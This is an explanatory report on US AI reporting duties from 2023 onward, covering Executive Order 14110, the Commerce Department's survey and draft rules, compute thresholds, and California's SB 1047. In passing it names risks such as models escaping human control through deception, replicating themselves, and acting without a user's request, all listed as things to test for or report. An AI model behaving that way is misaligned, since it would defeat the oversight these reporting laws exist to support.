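# The repeal and stalling of AI reporting requirements in the United States since 2023

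## What an AI reporting duty is and what legal authority can carry it

An AI reporting duty is a legal obligation on a company to give a government, usually in confidence, specified information about the AI models it builds or the computers it builds them on. The US federal government first imposed such a duty on the developers of the largest models through an executive order in October 2023. A new president revoked that order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the regulations that would have made the duty a standing one. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws. How long a reporting duty lasts depends heavily on the legal instrument that creates it, because instruments differ in who can end them and how much work that takes.

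### What governments want to know, and why they have to ask

The draft regulation that Commerce published in the Federal Register (2024) would have required a company to tell the department about its current and planned training runs. The company would also have reported who owns and holds a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it), how it protects them from theft, and the results of its red-teaming (structured attempts to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities). Owners of very large computing clusters, sets of networked machines that can train a model together, would have reported where the clusters are and how powerful they are. State laws have since required reports of safety incidents as well.

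Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Most of this information never leaves the company unless someone compels its disclosure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how much of it policymakers never see. Some of the secrecy has good reasons, such as intellectual property and security.

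Voluntary disclosure is not filling the gap either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on what they publish. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data and the computing power used in training were among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall comes from revised questions and newly scored companies. But Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, and AI21 Labs, one of the more open firms, stopped disclosing its training compute, which it had published the year before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, so a government worried about those systems can learn the least about them from what developers publish.

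Models that a company uses only in-house are the hardest for regulators to learn about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that these models, unlike released products, leave no traces through user complaints, outside research or competitors' analysis. The paper also describes a circular problem: to show that a company falls under a law, a regulator needs facts such as how much computing power the company used, but it often has no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. A duty to report without being asked helps, at least when companies obey it. A power to obtain documents on request doesn't help much, because officials have to know what to request and from whom.

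### Confidential reports and public disclosure

A public disclosure duty differs from a reporting duty in that the company must publish the information. A description of how a laboratory guards its model weights would help a thief as well as a regulator, so it is better suited to a confidential report. The Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 statute behind the federal AI reports, bars the government from publishing what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

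Outsiders cannot check confidential reports and may not notice when they stop. The value of these reports depends on whether an agency keeps receiving them, reads them and can act on them. A published document remains in circulation even if a legislature later repeals the duty to publish.

According to Kwon and Casper, California and New York require large developers both to publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risks and to send officials confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Companies keep the underlying test data, and neither law gives officials an independent way to verify the summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes fuller disclosures, covering what internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of them. The paper acknowledges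 that openness about AI-driven research could intensify the race between developers, but treats this as a minimal risk compared with the gain in oversight.

### Training compute, the usual trigger

Most AI reporting duties pick out the few companies they are aimed at by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This differs from a computer's performance, which is measured in operations per second. The federal scheme used both, with a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for a model and $10^{20}$ operations per second for a computing cluster.

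Take a cluster exactly at the second threshold. Lockwood lists the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic typical of training, so call it $10^{15}$. The cluster then needs

$$\frac{10^{20}}{10^{15}} = 10^{5} = 100{,}000 \text{ chips.}$$

Running flat out, it reaches the model threshold in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 11.6 \text{ days.}$$

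No real cluster runs at its theoretical peak, because chips wait for data from one another and faults interrupt the work. Meta got between 38% and 43% of peak when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At 40%, the 100,000-chip cluster would take $10^{6}/0.4 = 2.5 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, or about 29 days, and a cluster of Meta's size would take nearly six months. The cluster threshold therefore covers sites that could train a model past the reporting threshold in about a month.

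Commerce's draft counted one multiplication followed by one addition as two operations, so a developer who counted them as one would halve its total.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for a training-compute trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, but cannot estimate the model's abilities that early. Compute is also cheap to calculate and tracks capability reasonably well. Because it rises with cost, a compute threshold exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter to decide whom a regulator looks at, and using tests of the model to decide what happens next.

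A compute threshold also has weaknesses. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. People also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run because later fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute, though they accept that refinements after the main run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. Commerce's draft counted fine-tuning as training. The 1% figure dates from 2024, and the growing use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) since then makes it a weaker reason to exclude the later stages. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) criticised thresholds based on training compute alone.

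*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the regimes it examined had set up an independent technical means of verifying the computing power companies reported, or of finding training runs they had not reported. Whether the reporting duty is triggered therefore depends on the company's own account of its computing power. In principle, a cloud provider could confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model.

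### The legal instruments, from easiest to hardest to undo

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can drop without anyone's permission. The best-known set is the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (July 2023), which records eight promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks with governments, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Nine more companies signed over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on public evidence that they had kept their promises, and the average was 53%. On protecting weights the average was 17%, and 11 companies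 got zero. A zero means that a company published no evidence, so its security may still have been excellent, but outsiders could not tell because the White House had created no mechanism for monitoring the promises. The commitments outlived the 2023 executive order, but they contained nothing that a new president could revoke.

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. It takes effect without a vote in Congress or any public consultation, and a later president can revoke it in the same way. For example, in 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their workers that they did not have to join a union, and each of the next three presidents reversed the policy he had inherited (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, 2024). Courts can strike an order down, and Congress can override one that rests on a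 power Congress gave the president.

An executive order directs agencies, so it generally needs a statutory basis to impose duties on a private company. For AI reports, that basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that runs export controls and industrial surveys. The 2023 instruction to ask about AI came from a separate document, so a president could cancel it and leave the underlying power intact. The DPA's defense purpose also explains why Commerce justified its questions by the needs of military suppliers, although much of what it asked concerned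 safety.

The quickest way for BIS to use the power is a mandatory survey, a questionnaire that named companies have to answer. A survey needs no new regulation, but it does need a valid approval number from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Without one, nobody can penalise a company for ignoring the survey. BIS holds a standing approval for surveys of this kind. The obligation lasts only until the company has answered, and BIS can end the practice by no longer sending questionnaires. BIS still uses such surveys. Newsroom America carried the announcement of a joint survey with the Pentagon of about 500 manufacturing entities in November 2026.

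An agency that wants companies to report every quarter without a fresh request usually writes a regulation, normally through notice and comment. The agency publishes a draft and its legal basis, takes written comments for a set period (30 days for Commerce's AI draft), considers them, and publishes a final text with its reasons. Until the final text is published, the draft is a proposed rule that binds nobody, and the agency can withdraw it or never finish it. A proposed rule takes an agency far more effort than a survey, but it requires less of companies unless the agency finishes it.

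Final rules and interim final rules both have the force of law. An interim final rule takes effect when the agency issues it, and the agency takes public comments afterwards. To repeal either kind, an agency normally has to go through rulemaking again and give reasons that will hold up in court, which can take a year or more.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to cancel a rule. Agencies must send Congress their final and interim final rules before the rules take effect. A resolution cancelling a rule needs only a simple majority in each house and can't be filibustered in the Senate, but the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. A rule issued late in a president's term can be put to this vote in the next Congress. After a cancellation, the agency may not issue substantially the same rule again unless a new law allows it. Congress had cancelled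 43 rules this way by October 2026, 23 of them since the start of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026).

An agency can also leave a rule legally in force but announce that it will not enforce it. The announcement itself counts as a rule that the agency must send to Congress, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). In practice, though, the companies concerned do not have to comply with the original rule while the policy lasts.

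A statute is the hardest instrument to undo. Repeal takes a vote of both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto, and most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate. A court can strike down a statute that violates the Constitution. A statute can also expire. Congress has always given the DPA an expiry date and has renewed it more than 50 times. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that the act lapsed from October to November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that Congress then revived it, including section 705, until September 30, 2026. President Trump invoked the act again in October 2026 to raise oil production, which suggests that it was extended again (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). Any federal AI reporting duty that relies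 on section 705 depends on Congress continuing to renew the act.

State statutes follow the same pattern, with the state's legislature and governor in place of Congress and the president. A president cannot revoke a state statute by executive order, but Congress can override one by passing a federal law, which is called preemption.

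## 2023 to 2024: the executive order's reporting duties and two unfinished Commerce rules

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safety and security of AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 contained its reporting duties. Subsections (a) and (b) covered companies that built the largest models or owned the largest computing clusters, and relied on the Defense Production Act. Subsections (c) to (e) covered cloud companies whose foreign customers trained large models, and relied on the president's emergency economic powers. Commerce then issued a mandatory survey and proposed two rules, but only the survey ever legally bound any company.

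### What section 4.2 required

The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and escaping human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

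The reports covered training plans, model weights, security and red-team results, the same subjects that Commerce later put in its draft rule. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's standards body, to write guidance for red-teaming. Until NIST did so, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

- whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
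- whether it could find software flaws and write code to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

Section 4.2 did not require anyone to run safety tests, so a developer that ran few would have had few results to report. It required information "on an ongoing basis" and did not tie the reports to a model's release, although Shepardson (2024), writing for Reuters, described the order as making developers share safety test results before they released a system to the public.

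Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report that fact, along with the cluster's location and total computing power. The order left Commerce to define "large enough" but set interim thresholds of $10^{26}$ operations for a model and $10^{20}$ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster counted only if all its machines were in a single data centre and connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

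Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or protein data, had a threshold a thousand times lower, at $10^{23}$ operations. Far more organisations could reach it. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed perform about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, so they would get there in

$$\frac{10^{23}}{4 \times 10^{17}} = 2.5 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds} \approx 2.9 \text{ days.}$$

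The commerce secretary had to "require" reports from developers and cluster owners within 90 days, but only had to "propose" regulations on cloud customers. Those proposals were due within 90 days for reports on training runs and 180 days for identity checks by foreign resellers. Section 4.2 set no deadline for Commerce to finish either kind of rule.

### The survey of January 26, 2024

Commerce met the 90-day deadline for developers with a mandatory survey. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan at a Stanford event. The aim was to learn about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies, including their safety testing, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). BIS issued the survey on January 26, two days early, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use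 foundation models, and gave them 30 days to answer. Shepardson reported that Raimondo told Reuters she would see a refusal as "a red flag".

Very little is public about the replies. When BIS described the survey in the Federal Register that September, it referred to "companies that completed the survey", which implies that some did, but it gave no names, total or response rate. The DPA's confidentiality clause bars BIS from publishing what companies submitted. At a July 2024 hearing, Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, described the bureau's DPA surveys as "highly confidential and bespoke" (Senate Banking Committee, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any company refused to answer, or how good the answers were.

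The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says on its website that the duty to respond to a survey falls on "identified entities", so the bureau must already know whom to ask. A company that BIS had overlooked in January 2024 had no obligation to come forward. The replies also described a single moment, whereas the order called for information on an ongoing basis. BIS later called the survey a pilot.

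### The cloud proposal of January 29, 2024

Three days after the survey went out, Commerce published a proposed rule for companies that rent out servers and storage (infrastructure as a service). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined identity checks on foreign customers, which the government had been working on since 2021 in response to hacking, with a new reporting duty for large AI training runs.

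The identity checks came from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. Hackers abroad were renting American servers, using them for attacks and moving to new ones before investigators caught up. The order required Commerce to propose rules that would make providers verify their foreign customers' identities. Commerce asked for preliminary views in September 2021, received 21 comments, and published a draft rule 28 months later. By then Biden's order had added requirements for AI reports and for checks by foreign resellers.

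According to the National Law Review, the proposal was based on orders from two presidents, one from each party. Both orders used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president power over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency, in this case one over cyberattacks dating from 2015. In a message to Congress printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, Biden presented the new AI reports as a further response to that emergency. A president could therefore cancel Order 14110, and with it the instruction to collect reports on AI training, and Commerce would still have instructions to write the identity checks.

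The draft would have required each provider to run a customer identification program. Providers would have collected every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verified the identity of foreign customers and anyone who owned at least 25% of one. They would have kept the records for two years after an account closed or fell out of use, and certified their programs to Commerce every year. They would also have had to drop foreign resellers that failed to run similar checks. Commerce could have exempted providers that followed good security practices, and restricted or banned accounts from particular countries or people linked to cyberattacks.

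A separate section of the draft would have required AI reports from providers. A provider would have had to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. If a foreign company signed a contract for such a training run on March 1, the American provider would have had until March 16 to report it. If a foreign reseller made the sale, the reseller would have had to tell the provider by March 16, and the provider would have had to pass the report to Commerce by March 31.

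The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the planned start and end dates, and the type of AI chip. Providers know most of that from their own contracts and equipment. But Commerce also wanted the customer's policies for protecting model weights and any serious security breaches in the past four years, which a provider may be able to learn only from the customer.

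The draft's definition of knowledge included awareness that something was highly probable, and Commerce could infer that awareness if a provider deliberately avoided the facts. In one of the draft's examples, an American company invests in a foreign AI developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a large model.

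Unlike the duties on developers, this reporting duty applied to a company other than the one training the model, so a cloud provider's report could in principle reveal a training run that the developer had not disclosed. But Commerce proposed the duty only for foreign customers. If an American developer rented its computers from an American cloud company, the government would still have had to rely on the developer alone for information about its training runs.

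The draft did not set a compute threshold. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and revise them as the technology changed, and the order's $10^{26}$ figure would apply in the meantime. Civil fines could reach $250,000 per violation (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a $1 million fine or up to 20 years in prison.

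Commerce estimated that the rule would cover between 25 and 1,837 companies. The high figure added every telecommunications reseller in the country to the main providers counted in the low one, although Commerce expected that the rule would not apply to most resellers. Because of this uncertainty, its estimate of what the industry would spend each year on checking new customers ranged from about $78,000 to $71.5 million.

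In the 2021 consultation, many commenters supported keeping records on customers, but some argued that competent hackers would get past any identity check, and others warned that foreign customers would move to providers abroad. As concessions, Commerce left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, dropped the idea of verifying national identity numbers, and let each provider design its own checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) compared the checks to those that other industries already run to prevent fraud and the financing of terrorism. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, still objected. On April 29, the last day for comments, it wrote that it had "grave concerns" about the draft, which it said had "fatal flaws". It expected the draft to harm a wide range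 of internet companies, users who care about the privacy of their data, and eventually national security.

### The quarterly reporting proposal of September 11, 2024

BIS's second proposed rule would have turned the survey of developers and cluster owners into a standing duty to report. The main change was that anyone planning a large training run, or planning to acquire or build a large cluster, would have had to notify BIS without waiting for a questionnaire. The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres were also included. The rule would not have covered foreign developers working abroad, but the cloud proposal would have covered their training runs if they rented American servers.

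Under the text in the Federal Register, a company with anything to report would email BIS a short notice four times a year, on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. The notice would list the large training runs and clusters the company planned for the next six months, along with activity during the quarter that had just ended. BIS would then send detailed questions about training, weights, security and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them, and BIS could repeat this until it was satisfied. If BIS needed something clarified, the company would have seven days to reply, or could request more time.

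For example, a developer might plan a training run of $10^{26}$ operations for September and nothing else. The draft set no deadlines for BIS, so the dates of BIS's actions in this example are invented.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 15 | The developer emails its notice, which covers everything planned up to October 15 and so includes the September run. |
| May 1 | BIS sends its questions. |
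| May 31 | The answers are due. |
| June 10 | BIS tells the developer that the answers are incomplete. |
| June 24 | The corrected answers are due. |
| July 1 | BIS asks for a clarification. |
| July 8 | The reply is due. |
| July 15 | The next notice is due. It covers plans up to January 15 and lists the September run again. |
| October 15 | The developer reports the run as having taken place, and a new round of questions begins. |

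If the developer then had no more large runs or clusters to report, it would still have to email BIS to confirm this every quarter for the next seven quarters. The last confirmation would be due 21 months after the October notice, on July 15. After that, the developer would not have to contact BIS again until it had something new to report.

BIS would have learned about the run more than four months before it started, which is the main strength of the design. Safety results would have come much later, because testing can't be finished until the model is trained. Even if BIS sent its new questions on October 15, the answers would not be due until November 14, so a company could have released its model in October before the government saw the test results. The draft gave BIS no power to delay the training or the release.

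Quarterly notices also let a company decide on and finish a training run before having to report it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can complete a $10^{26}$-operation run in about 29 days. If a company with such a cluster decided on a run on April 20 and started at once, it would finish around May 19 but would not have to report the run until July 15. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, warned that quarterly reports could miss sudden breakthroughs and asked BIS to give itself the power to request extra reports in between.

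IAPS also wanted a voluntary channel through which employees and outside parties could report directly to BIS. The draft gave the bureau no way to find out that a company's answers were wrong or incomplete, and this channel would have provided one. Most ambitiously, IAPS suggested that BIS act as a clearing house, sorting the reports and passing safety-critical information to whoever needed it. That would have been harder to reconcile with the DPA's confidentiality clause.

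The thresholds differed a little from those in the order. BIS kept $10^{26}$ operations for models and said it would handle models trained mainly on biological data in a separate survey. For clusters it kept the $10^{20}$ figure but raised the network threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and it dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. The higher network threshold would have excluded some clusters with slower links but still covered the hardware that leading developers were using, since the machines that trained Meta's Llama 3 had 400-gigabit links. Dropping the single-site condition would have brought more clusters under the rule, because a company could no longer avoid the duty by spreading one fast network over two buildings. The proposal gives no reason for either change.

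BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the $10^{26}$ threshold. It expected reporting to take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two weeks of one person's time every quarter. BIS expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, though Commerce could limit the growth by raising the thresholds.

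BIS worried more about storing the information than about the paperwork. It called the data "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Records of the leading developers' security arrangements would have been an attractive target for spies. Kendler had told the senators in July that BIS needed roughly $100 million to replace "antiquated systems", and that its licensing staff relied on one from 2006.

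### Was the Defense Production Act meant for this?

The main legal dispute over section 4.2 was whether the DPA, a law about defense supplies, could be used to require reports on AI safety. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, saw a mismatch between a "Cold War–era law" and an order driven by concern about broad "societal harms", including algorithmic discrimination and job losses.

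In Congress, complaints about the DPA extended beyond AI. At the July 2024 hearing, Senator Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, accused the Biden administration of "acting out of the bounds of Congressional intent" in its use of the act, citing solar panel parts as an example. The criticism also mattered for the AI reports because the legal authority for them was due to expire on September 30, 2025, and the committee holding the hearing was considering whether and how to renew it.

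In its September proposal, BIS argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that the most capable general-purpose models could improve all of these products. It added that other countries were trying to build such models into their own defenses. BIS concluded that the government needed to know how many American companies could make these models, and what the models were like, so that it could decide whether to encourage more development.

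BIS also argued that the government needed safety information. An unreliable model in a weapon could cause a fatal accident, so the government needed to know how developers had tested their models. It also needed to know about security, because a hostile state might disable or manipulate a model that the military depended on. Foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons, and defense suppliers had to be ready for that. BIS used this last argument to justify asking about biological weapons and self-replication.

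The statute's wording favours BIS. Section 705 expressly allows studies of the industrial base, and the act's definition of national defense extends to homeland security. BIS also regularly used this power for high technology, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* cites a mandatory survey of the microelectronics industry under the same section. Lawyers who advise government contractors treated the AI proposal as a continuation of this practice, and Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) introduced it as an amendment to BIS's industrial survey regulations.

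The microelectronics survey is a weaker precedent than it looks, though, because Congress had ordered it by statute and had not voted for quarterly AI reports. Official descriptions of the AI reports also gave critics an argument, because they sounded more like the first stage of safety regulation than a study of defense suppliers. The order listed national defense as one purpose among others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the information vital for "ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the proposed rule contained no such standards.

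BIS had good reason to ask who owned large clusters, what models were in development and how well companies protected them, since the military may come to depend on these models. The red-team questions were harder to justify. BIS would have put them to every developer above the threshold, whether or not any defense supplier intended to use the model, and the argument that industry must prepare for an enemy's use of a technology would justify questions about almost any dangerous product. Still, the proposal would have required only information, given in confidence, from a few rich companies. BIS never published a final rule, so it never had to defend its reasoning against the comments.

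### Why neither rule was final by January 19, 2025

Some of the reasons Commerce finished neither rule are on record. The order set a deadline for proposing the cloud rule but not for finishing it, and the survey had already met the deadline for developers. BIS published the quarterly reporting proposal more than ten months after the order, and comments closed on October 11, 2024. That left 100 days until Biden's last full day in office, which is very little time even for a short rule that would affect at most 15 companies. BIS would have had to read the comments, decide on the thresholds and how to store the data, and write a final text with reasons. Commerce had classed both proposals as significant, so the White House budget office would have reviewed the final versions too.

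Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the unfinished cloud rule. Comments on it closed on April 29, 2024, almost nine months before the end of the term. But it was a much bigger rule, covering up to 1,837 companies, and a trade group called its flaws fatal. It had also moved slowly long before AI was added to it, with three years between Trump's order and the first draft. Most likely, Commerce struggled to decide which companies the identity checks should cover, and this delayed the AI reporting requirements, which it could have put in a separate rule.

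BIS was also short of money and staff. Kendler told the senators that its funding had stayed at $191 million in 2023 and 2024, while the number of export licence applications it handled had grown from just under 26,000 in 2013 to more than 42,000 a year. She was arguing for a larger budget in general and did not connect the shortage to either AI rule, so any effect on them is a reasonable guess. Commerce could still act quickly on AI when it made something a priority, as it did in January 2025 when it issued a large interim final rule on exports of AI chips and models.

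The November 2024 election may also have mattered. The new Republican Congress could have used the Congressional Review Act to cancel any rule that BIS finished so late, which would also have blocked a similar rule in future. Officials who thought the quarterly reports might be useful to a later administration therefore had some reason to leave the rule as a draft. There is no direct evidence that anyone at Commerce reasoned this way, and the shortage of time is enough to explain why the rule was not finished.

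The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Both rules were still proposals at the time.

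## 2024: California's SB 1047 and its veto

While Commerce was working on its two rules, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made AI developers disclose much more. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024 and said it drew heavily on Biden's executive order. The Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. As a statute, the bill would have been harder to undo than the federal order. But it combined disclosure with legal liability for disasters, and most of the fight was over the liability.

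### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to the governor, used the executive order's thresholds of $10^{26}$ operations for a model and $10^{20}$ operations per second for a computing cluster. The computing power used to train a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would itself have counted as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost more than $10 million.

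The cost condition would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about $1.44 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour, so a run at the threshold takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{1.44 \times 10^{18}} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours.}$$

If a cloud company charges $2 an hour for each chip, the run costs about $139 million and the bill covers the model, but at $1 an hour the run costs $69 million and the model is exempt. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

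### What companies would have had to disclose

The central document was the safety and security protocol, a developer's written plan for preventing its models from causing a catastrophe. It had to explain how the developer would test a model, how it would address the risk of others modifying the model, and when it would shut the model down. The bill required enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed the plan. Developers could redact trade secrets, confidential information and anything that would endanger the public.

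| Disclosure | Who would have received it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | The public and the attorney general (redacted), and the attorney general on request (in full) | Before training began, and within 30 days of any material change |
| Independent audit report | The same | Every year from 2026 |
| Statement of compliance | The attorney general | Within 30 days of first use or release, then every year |
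| Safety incident report | The attorney general | Within 72 hours |
| Cluster customers' records | The attorney general, on request | Operators would have kept them for seven years |

The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the statement of compliance. It would have described the catastrophes that the model might cause, the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them, and how the officer had checked that the company was complying. The statement would have been due within 30 days of the developer first using the model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. The bill would therefore have covered models that companies use only in-house. If a developer had begun using a new model to write its own code on July 1, for example, the statement would have been due by July 31.

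The bill would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Examples include the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request.

Unlike Commerce's draft rule for developers, the bill also included ways to catch false or incomplete disclosures. Auditors would have seen the unredacted documents and reported any violations. Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers could have gone to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that a developer was breaking the rules, or that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill would have barred employers from stopping them or retaliating.

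SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to identify each customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. The bill covered American customers as well as foreign ones, whereas Commerce's cloud proposal would have required AI reports only about foreign customers. But under SB 1047, operators would have handed over their records only if the attorney general asked for them.

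The attorney general would have enforced these duties in court. A developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill set no fine for reporting an incident late if the delay caused no such harm or threat, though the attorney general could have asked a court to order compliance. Cluster operators would have faced smaller fines, up to $50,000 for a first violation, whether or not the violation caused harm.

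### The duties that went beyond disclosure

The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Such harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, if these caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, its developer could not have released it or used it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

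Before training, a developer would also have needed cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut down the model and every copy under its control. If a disaster led to a lawsuit, the court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. Because the published protocol would have been evidence in court, developers would have had reason to write a good one but also to promise no more than they had to.

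A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the Government Operations Agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance. Neither the board nor the agency would have licensed models or approved their release.

### How the bill changed during the session

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, describes an early version of the bill that would have created the Frontier Model Division, a new state body to oversee developers. The division became one of the industry's main targets.

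In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill unless the legislature changed it substantially. The company objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer over inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted companies to design and publish their own protocols. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent danger of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, a poor protocol would make the company more likely to be liable.

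Wiener amended the bill on August 15 and met many of these requests. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, a section on uniform prices for computing power, and the criminal penalty for lying in official statements. They also made fines depend on harm or an imminent threat. "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", which critics had read as a demand for near-certainty, and a protocol's quality became a factor in judging whether a developer had met the new standard.

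The legislature conceded less on disclosure. Anthropic had asked for 15 days to report incidents, because a 72-hour deadline might distract the people dealing with the emergency, but the final bill kept the 72-hour deadline. It also kept the customer checks for cluster operators, which Anthropic said duplicated federal requirements, and the whistleblower protections for contractors. Anthropic had proposed that developers publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the Frontier Model Division. The final bill required developers to publish the protocols and send them to the attorney general.

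On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. It still worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred and how the state would run the audits.

### The arguments over the bill

Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, opposed the bill. In letters quoted by Local News Matters, Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders wrote that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech".

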